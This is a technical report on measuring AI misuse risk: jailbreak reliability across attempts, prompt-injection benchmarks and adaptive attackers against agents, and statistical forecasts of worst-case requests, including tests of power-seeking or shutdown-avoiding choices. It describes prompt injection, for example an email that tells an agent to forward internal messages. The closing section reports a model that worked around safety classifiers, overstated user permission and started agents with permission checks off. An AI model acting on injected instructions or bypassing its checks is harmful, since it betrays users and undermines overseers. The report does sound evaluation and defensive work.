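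Counting a jailbreak as successful only if it works on every attempt suits attackers who need reliability. Examples are someone who sells jailbreaks to customers, a criminal who builds a model into an automated fraud service, and someone whose ten-step task fails if the model refuses any step. A low score on this measure does not rule out misuse by the weapon maker, who needs only one success and could almost always get it within ten attempts using a jailbreak that works half the time.

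Monteuuis and colleagues found that raising k from 1 to 10 lowered measured success by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they compared. They therefore describe published success rates as inflated. But the drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it gave the same verdict each time. The drop therefore came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts on borderline answers, and is little evidence of how reliably the jailbreaks worked on the models. The simplest remedy for evaluators is to remove the randomness from the judge.

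An evaluator has to collect new answers from the target model to measure a jailbreak's reliability. Hughes and colleagues did this with prompts that had already succeeded once. When they sent the same text prompts another 100 times at temperature 1, the models gave harmful answers only about 30% of the time on average. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. Most of the prompts would be of limited use to someone selling jailbreaks, who needs them to work reliably, but would be enough for someone who needs only one harmful answer.

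### When attempts are not independent

The formulas for ASR@N assume that p stays the same for a given request and that attempts are independent. Real attempts can break these assumptions in several ways, some of which make the forecast too high and others too low.

If a service stores its answer to a prompt and returns the copy each time, 100 identical attempts have the same chance of success as one. For a request with a p of 1%, that chance is 1%, instead of the 63% that 100 independent attempts would give. Setting the temperature to zero has nearly the same effect, though answers from commercial services still vary a little. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature zero and compared the answers in pairs. The answers matched exactly in 98.5% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

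*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends a quick check, dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. A result far below 1 means the real N is smaller than the reported one. A result near 1 does not prove that the reported N is accurate, because two refusals with different wording count as distinct even if the same feature of the prompt caused both. Suppose one in 100 versions of a prompt always works and the others never do. An attacker who tries 100 new versions succeeds 63% of the time, but one who sends a single version 100 times succeeds only 1% of the time, even if every refusal has different wording.

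Account bans limit the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b, the chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / [p + (1 − p) × b].

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. An attacker with ten accounts would have an 84% chance, provided that the service can't link the accounts. For a provider that bans accounts, the useful value of N, the number of attempts, is therefore how many an attacker can make before running out of accounts, which depends on how hard it is to get new ones. Bans offer no protection when attackers run a model with public weights on their own computers.

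Patching changes p. Suppose a developer notices an attack after 50 attempts and cuts its per-attempt chance of success from 1% to 0.01%. The attacker's chance of at least one success in 1,000 total attempts then falls from nearly 100% to 45%. An attacker who sends all 1,000 attempts at once leaves the developer no time to patch, and a patch can't undo an answer the model has already given. Updates can also make a model more vulnerable, so a value of α measured on one version may not apply to the next.

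These cases mostly make the forecast too high. The forecast is too low when attackers learn from their failures, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their model. If the chance of success starts at 0.1% and is multiplied by 1.05 after each failure, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 93%. If each attempt's chance stayed at 0.1%, it would be less than 10%.

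## Attacks on AI agents: attempts, scenarios and stronger attackers

Tests of AI agents often include attackers who learn from their failed attempts. An agent is a model that uses tools on a user's behalf, for example to read email, edit code or operate a browser. The main danger in these tests is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it.

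In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker, as in a jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing who they are. If the attack works 1% of the time, it will compromise about ten of them.

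The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 measures this risk in several ways. Attacks on the same model succeeded in 0.07% of attempts in one test and 57% in another.

### A fixed set of attacks

One test is a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. The benchmark contains 1,804 of these attacks, each of which worked on several models. They cover 37 scenarios that involve coding, using tools or operating a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if it makes the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

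| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic counts only five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, that is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.02% to 0.16%. Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is probably real, but five successes are too few to show much about where its remaining weaknesses are.

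The attacks also came from people who were trying to break other models. Models that the competitors had targeted usually do worse on the benchmark, because many attacks exploit the details of a particular model. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not in the competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would hold up against an attacker targeting it specifically.

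### What more attempts reveal

Fifteen attempts are also too few to show whether a model is slightly vulnerable everywhere or very vulnerable in some places. An earlier Gray Swan benchmark allowed up to 100 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%.

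If all the cases in the benchmark had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded in almost every case. The last column below shows a simple mixture that fits the results much better, in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest.

| Attempts | Measured | All cases equally vulnerable | 63% of cases equally vulnerable, the rest safe |
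|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Other mixtures would also fit the three measurements, and in some of them the "safe" cases would start to fail after a few hundred attempts. The measurements rule out the possibility that all cases are equally vulnerable, but this became obvious only at 100 attempts. At ten attempts, the measured rate was within five percentage points of the equal-vulnerability prediction.

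### From 2.0% to 4.8% without a new model

In July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts on the newer benchmark, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported. In September the rate was 4.8%. A developer with a limit of 3% would have approved the model in July and rejected it in September.

The test had changed in the meantime. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that the July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic then dropped some older models that competitors had recently targeted. This let it use data it had previously left out, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. If every scenario counts equally and the original 28 still averaged 2.0%, attacks in the nine new ones must have succeeded about 13.5% of the time.

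New scenarios may not explain the whole rise. The September test was also the first to include fallback, in which an older model answers instead if a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity or biology risk in a request. The older model is usually Opus 4.8, whose rate in July was 5.5%. The two changes happened together, so the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Two hundred attempts in each scenario

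Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model that withstands them may still fail against new ones. It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by searching and learning from results. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade against newer models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts per scenario.

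The attempt-level rate is the share of all 8,000 attempts that succeeded. The scenario-level rate is the share of the 40 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is a max-over-samples target with k = 200. The last column below shows how many scenarios would have had at least one success if the successes had been spread evenly and independently across all 40.

| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if all were equally vulnerable |
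|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (about 741) | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (about 214) | 27 of 40 | about 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (about 24) | 7 of 40 | about 18 |

For all three models, the successful attacks were concentrated in some of the scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about 12% of the time in the 31 scenarios where any worked, but never in nine others, despite 200 attempts in each. If the success rate had been 9.26% in every scenario, even one scenario without a success would have been extremely unlikely. The roughly 24 successful attacks on Sonnet 5 came from only seven scenarios, an average of between three and four per scenario.

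This concentration may come partly from the attacker. If Shade finds an attack that works in one scenario and keeps using variations of it, its successes will be concentrated there, even if the model is just as vulnerable in a scenario where Shade never found a good attack. In scenarios where every attempt failed, 200 independent failures would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt, and that limit applies only to Shade.

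The gap between models depends on which rate we use. Fable 5.1's attempt-level rate is about 31 times Sonnet 5's, but it lost only about four times as many scenarios. Its attempt-level rate is also 3.5 times Opus 5's, but it lost 31 of the 40 scenarios and Opus 5 lost 27, which is a small difference for a test of this size.

An attacker who sends one email to thousands of strangers needs it to work on only some of them, so the attempt-level rate is the better guide to how many victims to expect. That rate may still be too low, because a sensible attacker would send the attack that had worked best in practice rather than an average one. The scenario-level rate is more relevant to a company that expects someone to attack its agent repeatedly.

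### The attacker matters more than the number of attempts

On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, 15 attempts at a coding scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.3% of the time. A single average attempt by Shade succeeded about 30 times as often, so the larger number of attempts can't explain the difference.

When the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5.1, one attack succeeded in 1,653 runs (0.06%) on the fixed benchmark, compared with a success rate of 9.77% against Shade. The scenarios also differed, but a gap of about 160-fold suggests that the fixed attacks were much weaker against this model than the ones Shade had learned.

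The two kinds of test give different results for where Fable 5.1 is most vulnerable. On the fixed benchmark, it did worst when operating a computer through its screen, with an attack success rate of 4.1% at 15 attempts. But when Gray Swan ran Shade on 14 computer-use scenarios, only two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded. A developer would therefore work on computer use first if they had only the fixed benchmark results, and on coding if they had only Shade's.

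In the same computer-use test, five attacks succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and two succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario. Attacks on Opus 5 therefore succeeded in a larger share of attempts but a smaller share of scenarios. Anthropic reasonably treats the difference in attempts as noise, and the difference between one scenario and two is no more informative.

The kind of task can greatly affect how often attacks succeed, even with the same number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, an older model, all failed in a coding environment, but that in computer use a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. The latter rate is consistent with attacks succeeding in 11 of 14 scenarios. If all 14 had been equally vulnerable, with a 17.8% success rate per attempt, attacks would have succeeded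 in every one within 200 attempts.

### A stronger attacker reverses the order

Gray Swan has since made a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The new version used the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts in each. The table gives attempt-level rates for models with thinking turned on. Probes are an extra safeguard that checks a tool's output for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

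| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looks much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but much less safe against the stronger one. With probes, Fable 5.1 goes from third place to first, ahead of Sonnet 5. Changing the attacker can also reverse the order of two settings of the same model. Thinking lowered Opus 5's rate from 3.61% to 2.68% against the older attacker, but raised it from 84.94% to 90.93% against the stronger one. For Sonnet 5, the effect of thinking changed in the opposite direction.

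The scenario-level results no longer separate the models well. Without probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and Fable 5, 38 against Fable 5.1 and 36 against Sonnet 5. To distinguish the models well when nearly every scenario is broken within 200 attempts, an evaluator has to compare attempt-level rates or allow fewer attempts.

This also affects how useful a safeguard appears. Probes cut Fable 5.1's attempt-level rate by 78% against both attackers. Against the older attacker, they also reduced broken scenarios from 31 to 18. Against the stronger one, the number fell only from 38 to 36, because most scenarios had so many successful attacks that some still got past the probes. The probes therefore help a company greatly against either attacker if the attacker gets one try, but give almost no protection against the stronger attacker if it gets 200.

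### When an older model answers

Much of Fable 5.1's result reflects Opus 4.8's behavior, because the cybersecurity classifier sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8 in the test with the older attacker. It sent 57% of Opus 5's requests there and none of Sonnet 5's. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so all the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered.

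Anthropic says that fallback explains almost all of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the other two models. But the share of requests that fell back can't explain the whole gap. Even if every successful attack on Opus 5 had gone through Opus 4.8, the success rate on Opus 5's fallback requests would have been at most about 4.7%, about half the 9.77% for Fable 5.1's. The requests the classifier diverted from Fable 5.1 must have been harder for Opus 4.8 to handle safely, or the attacks on them must have been better.

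With the stronger attacker, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests fell back. All the successful attacks were again on those requests, so attacks must have succeeded on nearly nine in ten of them, which is close to Opus 5's overall rate of 90.93%. Fable 5.1's overall rate was lower because it answered the other 2,826 requests itself and no attack on them succeeded. Attacks did succeed on some requests that Opus 5 and Fable 5 answered themselves.

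Fable 5.1 without the fallback may not be as close to immune as these results suggest, because the classifier determined which requests the model answered and may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Gray Swan could settle this by repeating the attacks with the classifier off, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave it on. The browser test also gives reason for doubt, since 29 of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded there without extra safeguards, eight of them without any fallback.

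The fallback also changed Fable 5's score. In June, Digital Applied (2026) reported that an adaptive coding attacker succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In September, with probes, the rate for Fable 5 was 2.42%. As expected, this is close to Opus 4.8's rate, because the September test included fallback and Opus 4.8 answered 99% of Fable 5's requests.

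Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that fallback occurs in less than 5% of sessions on average, so a test where it occurs 99% of the time is a poor guide to ordinary use. But an attacker can target any part of the product. If some tasks send an agent's work to a more vulnerable model, the adversarial worst case has to include that model, even if most users rarely encounter it.

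### How realistic is the attacker?

Anthropic describes its test conditions as "deliberately permissive." Shade trains on the same scenarios it later attacks and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what the victim's agent is doing, and each attempt makes detection more likely. By this argument, a result of 38 scenarios broken out of 40 is useful for finding weaknesses but does not predict how often attacks on real users will succeed.

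The point about repeated attempts is a good reason to distrust the scenario-level rate as a forecast, but a weaker reason to distrust the attempt-level rate. With probes on, the stronger attacker's attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 12.8% of the time on average, and a real attacker might need only one. An attacker can also practice on their own account first. The victim would then see one attempt, although the provider might notice the practice.

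The test is too easy for the model in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the older version of Shade on earlier Claude models and didn't train it further on the new ones. An attacker who could practice on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

A separate test of the coding agent Claude Code shows that a fixed list of scenarios can miss a successful attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes the test, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm to evaluate Claude Code's auto mode. Auto mode, now the default, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of tries.

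Both results can be correct. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, up to about 4% of such attacks could still work even though none of the 72 did. Rehberger searched for an attack that worked, so his success rate shows that a serious weakness existed but gives almost no information about the average attack.

His result is also relevant to how much a second safeguard helps. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both the probes and the classifier. If each misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same attacks, and an attacker will look for those. In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios, but the attacks had been written against an older model, Opus 4.7.

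In another test, all 6,000 attempts to extract secrets from an email agent running on Opus 4.6 failed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thinks AI developers have made prompt injection much harder through training. He still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures don't guarantee that the next attacker will fail. If the damage is reversible and small, a low success rate per attempt may be good enough.

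Testing with stronger attackers also makes it easier to measure progress. Fable 5.1 failed only five times on the fixed benchmark, so even a much safer model could hardly show an improvement. The stronger version of Shade leaves plenty of room to show one, and Anthropic plans to make it the main coding test for prompt injection.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI's latest models also score close to the limit on common robustness tests, according to the company's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by having it compete against models that learn to resist it, and uses it to find weaknesses before release. According to The Decoder, the company has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

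Developers publish very different amounts of detail about this risk. When VentureBeat compared them in mid-2026, Anthropic had reported results for four kinds of environment and for several different numbers of attempts. OpenAI had published one score against known attacks on its connectors, which link a model to a user's other apps and data. Google had published no comparable figure.

Outside test results, including Gray Swan's for Gemini 3.7 Flash, fill some of the gap. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, tests agents on long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, a buyer who looked only at the other benchmarks would have seen a perfect score for that model.

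Anthropic reports that its newer model Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the model's system card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. The November card for Fable 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). An improvement on every test is stronger evidence than an improvement on one, because the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 reversed when Gray Swan replaced the attacker.

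## Forecasting the worst request in a large deployment

Prompt injection tests allow at most a few hundred attempts per scenario, but a popular chatbot may receive billions of requests a day. A developer can try only a tiny fraction of that number before release, so the test will probably miss the request most likely to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed using the riskiest requests in the test to forecast how risky that request will be. Their forecast covers a longer list of requests, whereas the forecasts of jailbreak success described earlier covered more attempts at a fixed list.

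### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose users send n requests and the model answers each one once. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among the n requests.
- Behavior frequency is the share of requests whose p(x) is above some threshold, such as 50%. It counts only requests that cause the behavior routinely.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n answers shows the behavior. For independent answers, it is 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

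Worst-query risk is usually lower than the adversarial worst case because it covers only the requests users send, not every input an attacker could construct.

The three quantities can give very different impressions of the same deployment. Here are three imaginary deployments of 100,000 requests each:

| Requests | Worst-query risk | Behavior frequency (above 50%) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
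| All at 0.003% | 0.003% | 0% | 95% |
| One at 60%, the rest at 0% | 60% | 0.001% | 60% |
| Ten at 60%, the rest at 0% | 60% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

In the first deployment, someone who picked any one request and sent it 100 times would have only a 0.3% chance of seeing a failure. But the model gives 100,000 answers, so it will fail about three times on average, and the chance of no failures is only 5%. Fixing the model's response to a single request would barely reduce this risk, whereas in the second deployment it could remove the whole risk.

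Jones and colleagues saw something like the first deployment in their tests, where the aggregate risk could be high even when no single request had a high p(x).

### From ten scores to a forecast

Their method, the Gumbel-tail method, has six steps:

1. Estimate p(x) for each of the m requests in the test.
2. Turn each p(x) into a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), using natural logarithms. A higher p(x) gives a higher score.
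3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 requests, roughly one request in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and ten in 1,000 as high as the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ.
5. Set S to 1/n, where n is the size of the deployment, and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
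6. Turn the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The result is the p(x) that about one request in n should exceed, and it serves as the forecast of worst-query risk. The method uses a double logarithm because a straight line drawn through the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 1, which no probability can exceed. A score can take any value, and step 6 always returns a number between 0 and 1.

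A straight line in the scores means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose one request in 100 has a p(x) above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a p(x) above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it keeps shrinking by a third:

| Requests in deployment | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
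| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

An ordinary test with one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly find no failures here and would not indicate the numbers further down the table.

The same line gives the other two quantities. It reaches 50% at about 2.4 billion requests, so the forecast behavior frequency at a 50% threshold is one in 2.4 billion. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing n values of p(x), taking the common ones from the test and the rare ones from the line, and then apply the formula above.

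### Why a straight line?

The argument comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the highest flood in a century. By one of its main theorems, if the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable shape after suitable rescaling, that shape must belong to one of three families. One is the Gumbel family, and the other two arise from distributions with very heavy tails and from certain distributions with a fixed upper limit.

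Under a Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a score ψ is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(ψ − μ)/β), and μ and β set the distribution's location and spread. For high scores ε is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives

log S ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β,

which is a straight line with slope −1/β. This describes the maximum of a batch of requests, but the line carries over to single requests. For high scores, the chance that the highest of N requests exceeds ψ is about N times the chance that one request does, so switching between the two moves the line up or down without bending it.

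The theorem doesn't establish that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy as a reason to expect it. During training, a model's loss tends to follow a straight line when plotted against computing power on logarithmic scales, and picking the worst of n requests is also a kind of optimization. This analogy is suggestive at best. Even within the Gumbel family, the line used for the forecast can be a poor approximation for a test of realistic size. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast is too high when the scores have a thinner tail than the line implies, and too low when they have a heavier one. The case for the method therefore depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

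### How accurate were the forecasts?

For each of 19 chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests designed to draw out one key fact about the substance. They removed requests that already contained a keyword from the answer, then measured how likely four Anthropic models were to reply with one particular sentence stating the fact. They calculated this probability from each model's token probabilities, so they didn't have to sample any answers.

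From a test of 100 to 1,000 of these requests, they forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also made a log-normal forecast, which assumes that the scores of all requests follow a normal distribution and estimates its mean and spread from the whole test. The log-normal forecast therefore depends mainly on typical requests, while the Gumbel-tail forecast depends only on the ten riskiest requests in the test.

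| Measure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The difference in the second row may matter more, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

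The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In a plain-language summary, Jones and colleagues instead highlight 86%, the figure for forecasting 90,000 requests from 900. Neither percentage shows how large the misses were. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of over 1,000.

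A larger test helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the log-normal one. With 100 test requests and a deployment of 10,000, the simpler log-normal method was slightly better, with an average error of 2.10 compared with 2.15. With 1,000 test requests, the Gumbel-tail method's average error fell to 1.29, while the log-normal method's fell only to 2.03. This makes sense because the ten riskiest of 100 requests are a tenth of the whole test and reveal little about the extremes.

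A model can state the same fact in many ways, so one exact sentence is a narrow definition of failure. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained the keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that the deployment would be no worse than the worst test request. When the deployment contained a request with a p(x) above 50% but the test did not, the method predicted this correctly 75% of the time.

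The much smaller error is encouraging, but it is partly due to the higher probabilities involved. A forecast can't exceed 100%, so if the true worst-query risk is 10%, the forecast can be too high by at most a factor of ten. If the true risk is one in a billion, a forecast of one in a thousand is too high by a factor of a million and still looks reassuring.

### Power-seeking answers and unseen wordings

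The same researchers also studied undesirable choices that no user had asked for. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, which made it an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions. One answer to each question involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving the model's weights elsewhere. For instance, one question was whether it would rather help a government agency by analyzing its existing policies or by creating new ones. Here, p(x) was the probability of choosing the undesirable answer under a given system prompt.

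The forecasts of the highest p(x) were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when the test hadn't yet found a system prompt that makes the model prefer the undesirable answer, which is when a forecast is most useful. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

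Angell and colleagues later tested whether risks measured on some requests predict the risks of others. They took their estimates of p(x) for Grok-3's 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, put a random 30% in the test and treated the rest as the deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test requests with a p(x) of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 0.1% of test requests are above τ, the chance that at least one of 2,000 new requests is above it is 86%. Angell and colleagues found that such predictions closely matched the results in the deployment set.

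This is weaker support for the Gumbel-tail method than it may seem. Angell and colleagues used the observed distribution directly instead of fitting a line, so they could never predict a risk higher than the highest one in the test set. Their deployment set was only a little more than twice the size of the test set. Because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request in the deployment set had other versions in the test set. The result shows that risks carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, but not that they carry over to new subjects or that a line fitted to 1,000 requests still holds at a billion.

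### Looking inside the model instead

A few months earlier, Wu and Hilton had studied a related problem, estimating how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular token as its next output. At temperature zero, each input either produces the token or doesn't, so p(x) is always 0 or 1 and their estimate is of a behavior frequency. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few to see most of the target tokens even once.

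Some of the methods used importance sampling over inputs instead of answers. They searched for inputs that produce the token and then corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. Another method, which didn't need to find such an input, recorded the model's internal activity just before the output, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. That turned 65,000 real records into more than 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only roughly true.

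Importance sampling gave better estimates, but Wu and Hilton remained interested in the alternative because importance sampling relies on a search that can fail completely. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns its input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

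A later test on the same models was less favorable to importance sampling. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that without this adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest outputs, and recombining internal activity tended to overestimate. The paper's own method was closer to the truth on average, but recombination did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination for this reason, although its high estimates could be a drawback for a developer who has to investigate every alarm.

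These methods have so far worked only for single tokens in very small models. The Gumbel-tail method needs just an estimate of p(x) for each request, so developers can use it on large models today.

### Ten points and a missing kind of request

The forecast depends on only ten scores, so one unusual request can change it a lot. Suppose the ten highest scores in the earlier example lie exactly on the line. If the top request had a p(x) of 0.1% instead of 0.01%, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 requests would jump from 1.7% to 14%. Jones and colleagues found that averaging the forecasts from many different test sets cut the error in behavior frequency by about half, so much of the error in a single forecast came from chance in which requests the test included. A developer with only one test set can't reduce the error this way.

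Using more points would reduce the noise but would also bring in less extreme requests, where the line may not hold. Schwarzer and Niekum show that with ten points and the usual way of estimating rarity, noise makes forecasts too high on average. This may partly explain why only 34% of the forecasts in the original tests were too low.

Forecasts can also be consistently too low. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts labeled as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For some other measures from the same collection of chats, such as reply length, it was too high on average. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same safety margin.

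A forecast can be too low because the test misses a rare kind of request. Suppose one request in 20,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 95% chance of containing no such request, in which case its ten highest scores will all come from ordinary requests. But a deployment of 90,000 requests has a 99% chance of including at least one. The test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, but the test is too small to reliably include the rare kind, and no method that uses only the ordinary scores could fix that.

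Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its riskiest requests follow the line. On a small model that had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error about threefold.

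### When deployment differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and they tested only forecasts where this was true. But users may find new uses for a model after its release. If two requests in every million are of a new and dangerous kind, almost any comparison of test requests with real traffic will miss them, but a deployment of a million requests will probably contain at least one. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring p(x) on real requests after release and update the forecast, which would reveal gradual changes but not the first request of a new kind.

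Attackers are a bigger problem, because they don't draw requests at random. In the example, the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 requests is 1.7%. An attacker who finds that request and sends it 100 times has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. They can also reword it, keep the versions that work best and post them online for others to copy. The forecast describes many people who each try something once and learn nothing from the result. It may suit accidental failures or careless misuse by people who don't coordinate, but it gives no upper limit on what a determined attacker can do.

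### When a model behaves differently under test

The forecast also assumes that the model treats a test request like a real one. The easiest way to check this is to monitor real use. Anthropic monitors its models when they work inside the company, and it caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These behaviors occurred in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also reports a rate below 0.01%, and says the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

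At a rate of 0.01%, a test of 1,000 completions would find no cases 90% of the time, while a company that runs a million completions should expect about 100. These averages include only the cases that the monitoring caught and, as with models A and B, don't show how the cases were spread across tasks.

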